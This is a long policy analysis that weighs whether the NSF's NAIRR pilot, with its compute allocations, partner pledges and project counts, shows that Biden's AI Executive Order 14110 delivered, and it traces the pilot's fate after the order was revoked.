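# The NAIRR pilot as evidence that Biden's AI executive order delivered

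## What the order required, what NSF launched, and the claim made for it

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is a planned national infrastructure of computing, data, models and training for US researchers and educators to share. President Biden's AI order of 30 October 2023, Executive Order 14110, directed the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, to launch a pilot version. NSF launched the NAIRR pilot on 24 January 2024. During 2024 the White House cited it in three progress statements about the order, which led to the claim that the pilot shows the order delivered.

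The claim holds in a narrow sense, because NSF launched the pilot by the date the order set. The pilot is much weaker evidence that the order as a whole delivered, because the plan for NAIRR predated the order, the launch was one of about 150 requirements, and the pilot was small relative to the shortage it addressed. The pilot did outlast the order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In September 2026, NSF funded a center to turn the pilot into a permanent service.

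### Why academic researchers run short of computing power

Most AI models train and run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once. The largest training runs use thousands of them, while a university researcher usually has a handful. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. The typical respondent could use about four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting computing from a cloud company. A machine with eight Nvidia A100 chips cost less than $200,000 to buy, but roughly $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. Two-thirds of respondents rated their institution's computing three out of five or lower. The team recruited through word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, so these percentages are rough.

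The same team measured how long training takes on such hardware. Pythia-1B is a small language model with one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Training it from scratch on four A100s would take 18 days, even after the team tuned the process for speed. The 6.9-billion-parameter version would take 170 days. A researcher with four A100s for a few days can adapt an existing model or study its behavior, but cannot train even a small one from scratch.

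Not all the evidence shows a wide computing gap between universities and companies. In an earlier survey by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, academics spent less on computing than industry researchers but reported similar levels of hardware use, and most did not count computing among the major reasons they might leave for industry. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) may reconcile these results with the evidence of a gap. Among papers on foundation models (large models that other work builds on) at eight leading conferences, the median accepted paper used four GPUs, and GPU counts differed little between universities and companies. But industry dominated the upper range of total calculating speed. The median is based on only the roughly one in six papers that disclosed a GPU count. Still, the shortage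 seems to limit big experiments most, and the ordinary conference paper much less.

Ownership of AI supercomputers has shifted the same way. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), companies held less than 40% of the performance of the systems in its dataset in 2019 and about 80% in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. Academics can rent time on many of the private systems, but that is little help to those with no cloud budget. Of the notable AI models that the research group Epoch AI identified for 2025, 87 came from industry and one came from academia, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Companies also have the data, the engineers and the products, so computing is only one reason for that gap, but it is one that a government can do something about.

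Use of shared computing is also uneven within academia, and opening a system to everyone does not by itself change that. NSF has long shared supercomputers with researchers across the country, but *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that about 71% of the users of these national systems from 2014 to 2023 worked at R1 universities, the most research-intensive class.

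*Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) proposes NAIRR as the remedy for what it calls the "access divide". The report comes from the NAIRR Task Force, an expert group that Congress required in a 2020 law. The Task Force proposed a single portal through which researchers at universities, nonprofits and small companies could reach supercomputers, cloud services, datasets, software, test facilities and human help. Different partners would own and run the machines, and a central operating body would coordinate them. The Task Force wanted NAIRR to have both capacity, meaning room for many users, and capability, meaning enough power in one place to train resource-intensive models. It put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years.

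### What section 5.2(a)(i) required

Section 5.2(a)(i) of *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required the Director of NSF to launch a pilot program "implementing" NAIRR, working with whichever agencies the Director thought appropriate. The pilot had to launch within 90 days of the order, by 28 January 2024, and be "consistent with past recommendations of the NAIRR Task Force".

The order is loose about what the program must include. The program "shall pursue" the infrastructure, governance and user interfaces needed for "an initial integration" of computing, data, models and training, which would be available to the research community for AI-related work. Because an agency can pursue something without finishing it, a compliance check can establish little more than whether some integration exists.

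The Director also had to identify federal and private resources suitable for the pilot. The head of each agency that NSF chose for coordination had to send NSF a report within 45 days, by 14 December 2023, on what the agency could contribute. The report had to cover each resource's current status and availability, its technical format, the expertise the agency would provide with it, and the benefits and risks of including it. The order encouraged but did not require independent regulatory agencies, over which a president has less control, to do the same. The section did not require anyone to publish the reports.

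The omissions matter more for the claim. Section 5.2(a)(i) contains no amount of computing, no number of users or projects, and no money. Nor does it fix how long the pilot should run or when the full NAIRR should follow. The drafters did write figures into neighboring paragraphs:

- NSF had to "fund and launch" at least one Regional Innovation Engine, a regional research partnership, with a focus on AI within 150 days.
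- NSF had to establish at least four new National AI Research Institutes within 540 days.
- The Department of Energy had to set up a training pilot with the goal of 500 new researchers by 2025.

For NAIRR the verb is only "launch".

Part of the explanation is that, under the Constitution, Congress appropriates money and a president cannot do so by order. NSF noted in its February 2024 slides, *All About The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot Effort*, that NAIRR had no appropriation yet. In December 2023, Katie Antypas, director of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, told reporters that NSF had to build the pilot "with the resources that we have in hand" (GovCIO Media, *NSF to Launch National AI Research Resource Pilot in January*). Those resources were its existing authority and in-kind donations from technology companies. A far smaller pilot than the one NSF built could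 have met the order's wording.

### The launch

On 7 November 2023, eight days after Biden signed the order, NSF hosted people from federal agencies, universities and companies to begin designing the pilot. NSF launched it on day 86 of the 90 the order allowed.

In its announcement, NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D*, the agency listed ten other federal agencies and 25 outside partners. The agencies included the Department of Energy, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), NASA and the Department of Defense. Among the outside partners were Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, alongside nonprofits such as EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI. Partners gave in kind: cloud credits, time on machines, software licenses, datasets, access to models, training. NSF organized the work into four areas:

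- NAIRR Open, for open research, with one portal and a coordinated system for granting computing time.
- NAIRR Secure, which NIH and the Department of Energy led together, for research on data that needs privacy and security protections.
- NAIRR Software, to help AI software, platforms and tools work across the pilot's different systems.
- NAIRR Classroom, for teaching, training and outreach to new communities.

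The pilot began with computing systems that NSF and the Department of Energy already supported, rather than a new supercomputer. *NSF Launches AI Research Infrastructure Pilot* (Taylor, 2024) listed Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Delta in Illinois, Frontera and Lonestar6 in Texas, Neocortex in Pittsburgh, and a set of experimental AI chips at Argonne National Laboratory. The new parts were a shared point of access to these machines and the contributions that companies were due to add.

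Open datasets and models needed no application, and anyone could find them through the pilot's website, as Axios reported on launch day. For computing, researchers had to apply for an allocation, which is a grant of time on a system or of credits to use one. The first call ran until 1 March 2024. The NAIRR Pilot instructions called for a proposal of at most three pages covering the scientific goal, the computing needed, any help required from staff, and the team's experience. Reviewers considered whether the project fitted the theme of safe, secure and trustworthy AI, whether the method was feasible, whether the team was ready to start, and whether it needed advanced computing. Suitable projects included testing AI systems, making models easier to interpret, and protecting them against adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Work in healthcare, the environment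 or education had second priority. Researchers were to finish within six months and publish their results openly.

A broader call, which included cloud and other partner resources, followed on 6 May, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* page. NSF had said in its February slides that the call would open in late March, subject to systems and funding. Projects could now last twelve months, and reviewers considered requests monthly. There was no formal limit on how much computing an applicant could request, though reviewers would fit large requests to what was available.

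An allocation did not include research money. The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* told applicants that they should already have funding for the work itself, which in practice included paying the people who would do it. This is hard to reconcile with the aim of closing the access divide, because the pilot removed one large cost for researchers who already had grants but did much less for those who had none.

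NSF openly presented the pilot as a limited effort to make the case for NAIRR and learn how to build it. It called the pilot "a proof of concept to ignite the level of investment needed" for the full NAIRR. In slides for researchers, NSF described a "best effort" exercise that would try out every major element of NAIRR "at a limited scale", and it expected to support only 25 to 50 projects at first. Before the launch, Antypas called the pilot "modest". In its *Request for Information on Researcher and Educator Use Cases* (2024), issued the same day as the launch, NSF gave the pilot a two-year term and asked researchers what they would want from it.

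### How the White House used the pilot

In a fact sheet at the end of January 2024, the White House announced that agencies had completed every action due within 90 days. It listed the pilot first among the innovation items, called it "the first step toward a national infrastructure", and credited it with "catalyzing broad-based innovation, competition, and more equitable access to AI research". The first call for applications was still open, so the White House could only hope for these effects.

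In July, the White House reported that agencies had finished all the 270-day actions on schedule and that the pilot had given more than 80 research teams access to computing and other resources. In October, for the order's first anniversary, the White House said agencies had "completed on schedule each action" due in the first year, "more than one hundred in all". It listed the pilot first under "Harnessing AI for Good", with over 150 teams in 34 states now working on subjects from deepfake detection to medical diagnosis.

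The three fact sheets pair a blanket statement of completion with a list of accomplishments, but none contains an explicit argument that the pilot shows the order succeeded. Others made the connection more loosely. When Trump revoked the order, the trade publication MeriTalk listed NAIRR, rather than the NAIRR pilot, among the order's "major initiatives". This credits the order with the resource the Task Force had planned, although NSF had launched only a trial of it by then.

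To say that NSF carried out an instruction, one needs only the record of the launch. To say on the strength of the pilot that the order delivered, one needs five premises:

1. The task was done. NSF launched a pilot by the deadline, and the pilot matched what section 5.2(a)(i) asked for.
2. The order caused it. Without the order, NSF would have launched no pilot, or a later or lesser one.
3. It represents the order. The fate of this one requirement is a fair guide to the fate of the rest, including those on safety testing, civil rights and the government's own use of AI.
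4. It was large enough to matter. The computing and other resources made a real difference to the shortage among academic researchers.
5. It lasted. The pilot, or something built from it, went on serving researchers after the two-year trial and after the order itself had gone.

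## Whether the order was carried out, and whether it caused the pilot

The White House relied on the agencies' own reports when it announced in January 2024 that every task then due was complete. "Agencies reported that they have completed all of the 90-day actions", it wrote in a passage that MeriTalk quoted. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, and two other Stanford groups compared such reports with public evidence in a spreadsheet, the Stanford tracker. It divides the order into 150 requirements and lists each one's wording, responsible agency, deadline and any evidence that the agency acted.

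### What the Stanford tracker confirmed

The team recorded what the White House and the responsible agency had each said about a requirement, and then gave its own verdict using one of three labels:

- "Implemented" means that public evidence other than the White House fact sheet shows full implementation.
- "In progress" means that the agency has done only part of the task, that the extent of its progress is unclear, or that the task needs continuing action.
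- "Not verifiably implemented" means that the team found no conclusive evidence of full implementation.

An agency can act without leaving a public trace, so the last label does not mean that the agency failed. For example, the main early evidence that the Department of Health and Human Services had set up its AI task force was a senior official's oral testimony to Congress. The team confirmed the task force through press reports and its own contacts with the department.

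The team published its first results in Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024). A White House fact sheet had reported all 21 requirements due within 90 days as complete. The team verified 11 of them (52%) as fully implemented and eight (38%) as in progress, and could not confirm the other two. The gaps included steps the Department of Transportation was supposed to have taken on AI in transportation. The fact sheet was the only specific evidence for those steps.

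The success rate is therefore 52%, or 90% if work in progress is counted. The lower figure is somewhat unfair to the agencies, because some of the eight tasks called for continuing work that no agency could have finished by day 90.

The order asked NSF only to launch the pilot. Stanford HAI used the launch as its example of a well-verified item because there was a working website and NSF, other agencies and outside partners had all announced it. Stanford HAI split section 5.2(a)(i) into two items in its tracker, the launch and the reports that other agencies were due to send NSF by mid-December, and marked both as implemented.

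The evidence that agencies submitted their reports is weaker. It is mainly an NSF spokesperson's remark in January that federal partners had submitted proposals, and NSF's list of what each partner was contributing. Neither shows that the reports were on time or covered everything the order required.

The pilot was broadly consistent with the NAIRR Task Force's recommendations, as the order required, though the tracker entry does not address this either. The Task Force had proposed a pilot as an option, to get resources to researchers sooner. But it expected the pilot to run alongside the construction of the full NAIRR, starting with authorization and funding from Congress. Congress had provided neither, and NSF ran the pilot without building the full NAIRR. The order asked only for the pilot, so the premise that NSF did the task is sound.

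The last count published in Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* is better for the White House than the first. The team confirmed 49 (71%) of the 69 requirements that were due within 180 days and that the White House had reported as complete. That count may be slightly too high, since the notes beside at least two of the tasks marked "implemented" describe work still in progress.

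The team last updated the tracker on 18 June 2024 and discontinued it after Trump revoked the order. The count of 69 excludes the other 81 requirements, which had later deadlines or none. When the White House said in October 2024 that agencies had completed more than 100 actions on schedule, there was no newer Stanford count to compare with that figure.

### Why the pilot is a poor guide to the rest of the order

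The pilot would have launched on time whether the whole order had succeeded or agencies had done only the easy tasks, so the launch is weak evidence of which happened. Its value as evidence depends on how similar the pilot was to the other 149 requirements, and in several ways it was not very similar.

The order set a deadline for the NAIRR pilot. Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) sorts the order's requirements into three types. "Time-boxed" requirements have a set date, "ongoing" ones call for regular or continuous action, and "open-ended" ones call for an action but give no date. About 72% of the requirements were time-boxed, and the other 42 had no deadline. In their research on earlier AI orders, the Stanford researchers could verify a considerably higher share of dated tasks than undated ones. In the Biden order, 90% of the safety requirements had deadlines, compared with 64% of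 those on civil rights and half of those on workers and on privacy.

The pilot was also visible to outsiders, because a new program needs a website, applicants and partners. Many of the order's other tasks were confidential reports or instructions to "consider" doing something, and an agency can consider something in a single meeting. The table compares the launch with five other requirements as of the tracker's last update.

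| What the order asked for | White House | Stanford team |
|---|---|---|
| NSF: launch the NAIRR pilot | Complete | Implemented |
| Commerce: make developers of the most powerful models report on training and safety tests | Complete | In progress |
| Labor: report to the president on support for workers displaced by AI | Complete | Not verifiably implemented |
| State: consider new criteria for the skills list that affects some exchange visitors | Complete | Not verifiably implemented |
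| Homeland Security: review immigration routes for AI experts | No statement | Not verifiably implemented |
| Justice: support agencies in enforcing civil rights law where AI is involved | No statement | No status |

The Commerce requirement probably mattered more than the pilot to people worried about dangerous AI systems. In January 2024, the Secretary of Commerce said her department was using the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over industry for national defense, to make companies hand over their safety data. But the department did not disclose which companies had to comply. The Stanford team also noted that full implementation would require the department to keep collecting and evaluating the information. The pilot's successful launch at NSF is not evidence that Commerce did this well.

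Even among tasks that the team confirmed, "implemented" often means that an agency produced a document or held an event. Under the order, Commerce had to propose a rule requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who train powerful AI models. Commerce completed the task by proposing the rule, although a proposed rule does not yet bind any company. The team also marked the Department of Energy's training pilot as implemented because a web portal listed AI training and education programs. That does not mean the department trained the 500 researchers it was aiming for.

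The order's civil rights provisions offer a similar contrast. The order told the Justice Department to convene the heads of federal civil rights offices to discuss AI, and the department published a summary of the meeting in January 2024. The meeting was meant to help with another task in the order, supporting those agencies in enforcing the law against discrimination that involves AI, but the tracker has no status for that task. As with the meeting, one can confirm that the pilot launched without knowing whether it achieved its purpose.

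Other checks suggest that agencies carried out the order reasonably well, though the results depend heavily on what one checks. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that agencies fully carried out all 13 requirements it examined. GAO had chosen requirements with clear expectations for what agencies should have done by March 2024, so a high score is less surprising than it would be for a random sample.

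A harder test is whether many agencies complied with the same instruction. The order led the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president, to issue a memo on managing the government's own use of AI. Each agency had to appoint a Chief AI Officer and publish a plan for complying, or state in writing that it did not use AI. Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, searched the public records of 266 agencies up to October 2024.

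Most large agencies complied. Of the 35 largest, 30 (86%) had published a plan or a statement, a big improvement on the 2019 AI order, under which only five of 40 agencies (12%) had published the required plans. Of the 24 main departments and agencies, 19 met the memo's deadline and the other five followed within weeks. The White House had said that agencies missed none of the order's deadlines. The five late plans do not strictly contradict this, because the memo set their deadline.

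Small agencies complied less consistently than large ones. Only 80 of the 266 agencies (30%) had publicly named a Chief AI Officer, although 33 of the 35 largest had. About nine in ten of the named officers already had another major job, such as chief information officer. The plans that agencies filed also varied in substance. Of the 42 agencies that filed one, 25 reported developing internal guidance on generative AI, 14 said they were setting up safeguards and oversight, and nine explained how the safeguards worked. Wang and colleagues relied on public information, so agencies may have done more than these figures show.

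The Stanford counts and the comparison with the 2019 order are better evidence than the pilot that Biden's order delivered. The counts cover dozens of tasks, and the comparison shows that agencies responded better than they had before. The pilot adds one success to that record, from the type of task most likely to succeed.

### Whether NSF would have launched a pilot anyway

Congress began work on NAIRR before Biden took office. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 required NSF to set up the NAIRR Task Force in consultation with the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president. The Task Force was to study whether a shared research resource was feasible and advisable, and to propose a roadmap for building one. NSF and OSTP launched the Task Force in June 2021 with 12 members, drawn equally from academia, government and private organizations. Over 18 months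 it held 11 public meetings, spoke to 65 experts and twice asked the public for information. It delivered its final report, which included the optional pilot, in January 2023.

In March 2023, OSTP and NSF set up a working group of 14 agencies to develop NAIRR further, according to a chronology in NSF's slides for researchers. Congress was also considering a bill, S. 2714, to write NAIRR into law by amending the 2020 legislation. But when Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, Congress had neither passed the bill nor appropriated any money for NAIRR. Eight days later, NSF held its first planning meeting for the pilot.

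The order can be read as having started the pilot. *2 Years Into NAIRR Pilot, Shared Infrastructure Boosts AI Innovation*, a December 2025 article in Government Technology, traces the pilot's "original impetus" to the order and mentions neither Congress nor the Task Force. The order can also be read as having given a deadline and the president's backing to part of a plan that Congress had already commissioned.

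The order directed NSF to follow the Task Force's past recommendations, which suggests that the pilot did not originate with the order. NSF also said that the Task Force's report informed its planning for the pilot. The most direct evidence is in FedScoop's *National Science Foundation convenes first meeting on NAIRR pilot following Biden order*, which quotes an NSF spokesperson as saying that the 14 agencies had been meeting since the spring, "discussing the plan for the pilot and potential contributions from agencies". If so, federal officials were working on a pilot at least four months before the order. However, the spokesperson said this after Biden signed the order, and agencies can discuss a plan for years without acting on it.

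The speed of the launch also suggests that NSF had started work before the order. Without that earlier work, it would have been hard to design the program, recruit dozens of partners and open a first call for applications in 86 days. Stanford HAI made a similar point about the order as a whole in November 2023, saying its short deadlines might reflect work already underway.

Still, the order seems to have affected the timing. NSF did not launch the pilot in the nine months between the Task Force's final report and the order, but launched it less than three months after the order. NSF's director told FedScoop in November 2023 that the agency was still working with OMB and Congress on the budget it would need to complete the pilot, so the pilot's funding was apparently not settled when the order came. A month later, Tess deBlanc-Knowles, an NSF official who worked on the pilot, told reporters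 that tight timelines were a challenge but that "it's good to have those deadlines move forward fast", according to GovCIO Media.

Presidential backing may also have helped bring in partners. About 100 representatives of agencies, companies and nonprofits, including prospective providers of computing and data, came to the planning meeting a week after the order. The turnout shows strong interest, but not how many had already agreed to contribute.

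The order's effect is hard to separate from that of the earlier planning, because some of the same people may have been behind both. OSTP, which is part of the White House, had co-chaired the Task Force and was leading the working group with NSF when Biden signed the order. Officials who already wanted a pilot may have used the order to get a firm date for it. If so, the order was one step in their plan, and what would have happened without it depends on what else they would have tried.

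Several kinds of document could show that the pilot was coming anyway:

- a launch schedule or a draft call for applications from before 30 October 2023
- an earlier budget that set aside money or computing time for the pilot
- written commitments from agencies or companies that predate the order

None of these appears to be public. The spokesperson's remark comes closest, but it shows preparation, not a decision to launch. There also seems to be no public record that NSF meant to wait for Congress. Such a record would be the best evidence that the order was decisive.

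The order most likely brought forward a pilot that NSF and its partners were already preparing. If so, the premise holds in its weaker form, that NSF would otherwise have launched later or with less. Any estimate of the delay is a guess. NSF might have needed only a few more months, because it could share its existing supercomputers without a new law. But if it had waited for Congress to fund NAIRR, it would still have been waiting when the pilot opened.

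## How large the pilot was

The pilot gave several hundred research teams free access to computing, models and data, but the amount of computing was small. By mid-2024, projects had received about as much time on the main federal machines as 135 Nvidia H100 AI chips could supply in a year. Meta and Microsoft had each bought more than 150,000 H100s.

### The first six federal systems

The best public estimate comes from CSET, a research center at Georgetown, which looked at the six federally supported systems available in April 2024 and updated its figures that August. CSET measures the amount of computing work in FLOPs (arithmetic operations) and a machine's speed in FLOPS, with a capital S (operations per second).

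CSET put the combined speed of the six systems at 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 × 10^18 operations per second. About 5,000 H100s would supply the same speed.

The pilot never had all of that capacity, because most of the machines also served other sciences and many were already nearly full. CSET therefore made a second estimate, multiplying each system's speed by the time AI projects had received on it. By June 2024, these projects had received about 3.3 million hours on individual GPUs or on nodes, the separate computers that make up a cluster. CSET converted these hours to 3.2 yottaFLOPs, or 3.2 × 10^24 operations.

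Two calculations put that number in proportion:

- **Days of full capacity:** 3.2 × 10^24 operations ÷ 3.77 × 10^18 per second ≈ 850,000 seconds, or about 10 days.
- **Share of GPT-4:** CSET estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4 would take all six systems 64 days, which implies about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. The allocations come to about 15% of that.

The GPT-4 comparison is rough because OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing it used and CSET assumed that every chip would run at full speed. The allocations also cover only the pilot's first five months.

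Summit, a machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, accounted for 87.5% of the capacity figure. Few pilot users could benefit from it, because applicants needed a project that would use at least a fifth of the machine, or about 5,500 GPUs.

Summit, the pilot's largest machine, was also near the end of its life, and the Department of Energy had planned to shut it down in 2023, after five years. According to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (2024), managers kept it for another year because it was still fast, scientists still wanted it and the data center had room. They announced the program for that extra year in September 2023, a month before Biden signed the order. The program gave 108 projects more than 19 million hours on Summit, compared with the pilot's 3.3 million hours on all six systems. Although the units may differ, Summit was used mostly for work outside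 the pilot.

CSET expected Summit to retire in October 2024. Oak Ridge National Laboratory officially set the date for 15 November, less than ten months after the pilot's launch. Without Summit, the original systems had about 600 H100 equivalents left.

CSET's estimate excludes systems that joined after April 2024 and most of what private partners gave. It also excludes 750,000 of the 3.3 million hours, because the pilot's project list did not tie them to a particular system. If each of those was an hour on one H100, they would add over 60% to the 3.2 yottaFLOPs.

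### The machines that replaced Summit

NSF partly filled the gap with newer machines. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) listed five federally supported systems with a total of 1,360 H100-class chips in January 2026: Vista in Texas (608), DeltaAI in Illinois (456), Expanse AI in San Diego (136), and smaller systems in Pittsburgh and at Purdue University (80 each). Older GPUs on the list, including about 900 A100s, bring the total to roughly 2,000 H100 equivalents, less than half the 2024 figure, which included Summit. These numbers appear to cover whole systems, which the pilot shares with other users.

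Horizon, a supercomputer in Texas, would have 100 times the AI capability of Frontera, one of the original six, according to Bates in *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. If NSF and CSET measure capability the same way, Horizon would have the equivalent of over 20,000 H100s. But it will serve all of open science, and NSF is paying for it through a separate program. It was due to start work during 2026, and in September NSF was still using the future tense for the facility that will house it.

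### What companies pledged and what researchers used

NSF has published what each private partner promised. The largest pledges of computing and model access were:

- **Nvidia:** $30 million in support, including $24 million of time on DGX Cloud, its rented AI computing service.
- **Microsoft:** $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud.
- **Voltage Park:** one million GPU-hours. Voltage Park's *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025) specifies that these are H100 hours. They equal about 114 chips running for a year.
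- **OpenAI:** up to $1.25 million in access to its models.
- **Cerebras:** up to four exaFLOPS of computing on its AI chips.

The pledges with a dollar value total about $57 million, nearly 90% of it from Nvidia and Microsoft. The pledges were large compared with the federal contribution. At CSET's conversion rate, the million hours Voltage Park pledged alone equal about 85% of the computing that projects had received on the six federal systems by mid-2024.

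Pledged computing may go unused, though, because researchers first have to win an allocation and adapt their software to an unfamiliar system. The pledges are also hard to measure. Cerebras pledged more speed than all six federal systems had together, but NSF's description does not give the number of hours, so nobody can work out the amount of computing from it. Cloud credits are counted at the seller's own prices, so $20 million in credits may cost the seller much less than that to provide.

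That last step can take a lot of help. NSF paid a team at the San Diego Supercomputer Center to help pilot projects run on Nvidia's cloud, according to ACCESS, NSF's program for sharing supercomputers. In *Two Years In*, OpenMined, a nonprofit that contributed privacy software, concluded from its first year as a partner that "simply listing resources on a portal is not enough".

There is some evidence that the pilot delivered. Antypas (2025) reported in *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* that 80% of partner resources were "engaged and being utilized". She counted 172 projects with industry support and 266 with agency support, and some projects had both. The 80% could mean that researchers were using most of the items on offer, or that they had used most of the items' total value, which would be much more impressive.

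By September 2025, the pilot listed Nvidia's DGX Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud as "On Pause", according to *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025). All three were still paused in January 2026. Researchers may have used up what the companies gave, which would be a success, or the companies may have stopped giving. There appears to be no public account of how much of each pledge researchers received.

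### How many people the pilot reached

The number of projects grew steadily, but the published counts use different units. The University of Arizona (2025) reported 35 projects with computing in May 2024. OpenMined's *One Year In* takes its figures from the pilot's first annual meeting, and NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* adds a count of students. The last figure in the table comes from Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026).

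| Date | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 35 projects with computing | University of Arizona |
| July 2024 | Over 80 research teams | White House |
| October 2024 | Over 150 awards for research and education | Bates |
| February 2025 | Over 250 research projects and 22 classroom awards | OpenMined |
| April 2025 | 350 approved projects | Antypas |
| Early 2026 | More than 600 research teams and 6,000 students | NSF |
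| September 2026 | Over 800 research projects | NSF |
| September 2026 | About 900 research teams and educators | Bruch |

The number of awards can differ from the number of research teams, because a team can hold more than one award and an award can go to a class. In October 2024, the White House counted 150 "teams" where NSF counted 150 awards. None of the figures shows how much each project received.

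NSF does not seem to have published how many requests it rejected. *Broadening Access to AI Resources* (Antypas, 2024) reports that the first call drew more than 150 requests. The 35 projects with access in May were less than a quarter of those, though others may still have been waiting. By April 2025, NSF had received over 600 requests and approved 350 projects, or a little under 60%. The rest include pending requests as well as rejections.

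Some proposals were rejected for reasons other than a shortage. Michael and Middelkoop warned applicants that reviewers reject proposals whose calculations do not add up. Their example of a weak request was for 18,000 node-hours on Lonestar6, with four A100s per node. That would have taken two months on all 48 of the A100s that Lonestar6 offered.

Researchers asked for far more computing time than the pilot could supply. They had requested nearly 100 million GPU-hours by February 2025, according to OpenMined. The 1,360 newer chips on the January 2026 list would supply about 12 million hours if they ran nonstop for a year and served only pilot researchers. Some applicants probably asked for more than they needed, but total requests would have to be about eight times the actual need to explain the difference.

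The pilot had projects in 42 states by April 2025 and in all 50 by 2026, but 69% of requests in its first year came from research-intensive (R1) universities. Allen and Taufer found a similar share, 71%, on the older national systems, though they counted users rather than requests.

### Compared with the full plan and with industry

The Task Force's six-year plan for NAIRR was far larger than the pilot, at $2.6 billion. According to the breakdown quoted in HPCwire, $2.25 billion would go to computing and other resources, in three rounds of $750 million at two-year intervals. FedScoop put operations at $55 million to $65 million a year, which accounts for the rest.

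*Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Texas A&M was investing $45 million in a system with 760 GPUs of the H100's generation. That is more than the original six federal systems had in H100 equivalents after Summit retired. At that price, one $750 million round would buy about 12,700 chips, more than double the pilot's initial capacity.

Even that would be small next to what the largest companies were buying. Meta had said it would buy 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, and the pilot's 5,000 H100 equivalents were less than 2% of that.

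The gap has probably grown since. Shu and colleagues estimate that computing capacity grows about 18% a year at universities, 43% at national laboratories and 78% in industry. At those rates, the ratio of industry's capacity to universities' grows by about half every year. Drawing on Epoch AI data, Allen and Taufer wrote in November 2026 that the computing used to train notable AI models had been doubling about every five months. If that pace held between April 2024 and January 2026, the computing used to train such models grew about 18-fold while the pilot's federal capacity fell by more than half.

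### Whether a small pilot could still matter

Several groups argued that a pilot of this size could not solve the shortage. Brookings, a think tank, said universities would ultimately need "numerous large-scale GPU clusters", as well as training and local experts. Commentators told TIME in January 2024 that the pilot was only a first step and that closing the gap would take sustained government investment. Stanford HAI (2025) urged the Trump administration to fund NAIRR fully to keep AI development from becoming too concentrated in a few companies.

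Other critics objected to how much NAIRR would depend on those companies. In 2021, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two groups that research technology's effects on society, told the Task Force that its plan fell far short of democratizing AI. They expected NAIRR to subsidize the technology giants that control the infrastructure, according to FedScoop's *Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech*. After the pilot launched, Sarah Myers West of AI Now told Marketplace (2024) that all roads in AI "lead back to a small handful of large tech firms".

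Google and IBM representatives rejected the 2021 criticism, arguing that no company would have a monopoly if NAIRR used several cloud providers, according to FedScoop's *Big Tech promotes multi-cloud model to democratize access to NAIRR*. Both companies sell cloud services, so they had an interest in that answer. The pilot did use several providers, but it still lost three of them at once.

The subsidy argument fits the pilot less well than it fits the full plan, because the companies mostly donated their services instead of selling them. They may still gain future customers among researchers who learn on their platforms. The argument about dependence is stronger, because contributions to the pilot were voluntary and even the newer public machines run largely on Nvidia chips.

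NSF said from the start that the pilot was a trial, so its defenders can argue that it could make the case for NAIRR without matching Meta's scale. But this argument weakens the White House's claim, because a successful trial shows that a larger program might work, not that the shortage has eased.

Another reply is that much useful research needs few chips. KnotGym, a project at Cornell University, used one of the pilot's start-up allocations, which last up to three months on a single system, to test how well AI models can tie and untie knots in a simulated rope. The models managed simple untying but did worse as the knots became more complex. This small allocation was enough to produce work the team presented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. KnotGym is weaker evidence of broad access, because Cornell is an R1 university. A better example is Southern Oregon University, which has few computing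 resources of its own and used the pilot to teach machine learning to undergraduates.

The pilot also supported a little research that needs many chips. *Hubble* (2025) is a set of language models built to study how such models memorize their training data. The team used 200,000 A100 hours on a cluster of 64 GPUs, which is about 130 days of continuous work. A researcher with four A100s, about the number of GPUs a typical academic can use, would need almost six years.

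The pilot was large enough to matter to the Hubble team, but all the computing that CSET counted as allocated on the federal systems by mid-2024 would have covered only about 14 projects of Hubble's size. Hubble itself ran on Nvidia's DGX Cloud, one of the three services the pilot later listed as paused.

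## What happened after the order was revoked

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, four days before the pilot's first anniversary. His administration kept the pilot, included NAIRR in its own AI strategy and, in September 2026, funded a center to run a longer program. The center can spend that money on coordination and user support but not on computers for researchers. Congress had still not written NAIRR into law when NSF made the award.

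### What the revocation ended

The revocation ended the order's instruction to NSF to launch a pilot, but NSF had already done so a year earlier. An executive order directs how agencies use powers and money they already have, so revoking one does not by itself close a program. The pilot had its machines and partners, so it could continue unless someone decided to stop it.

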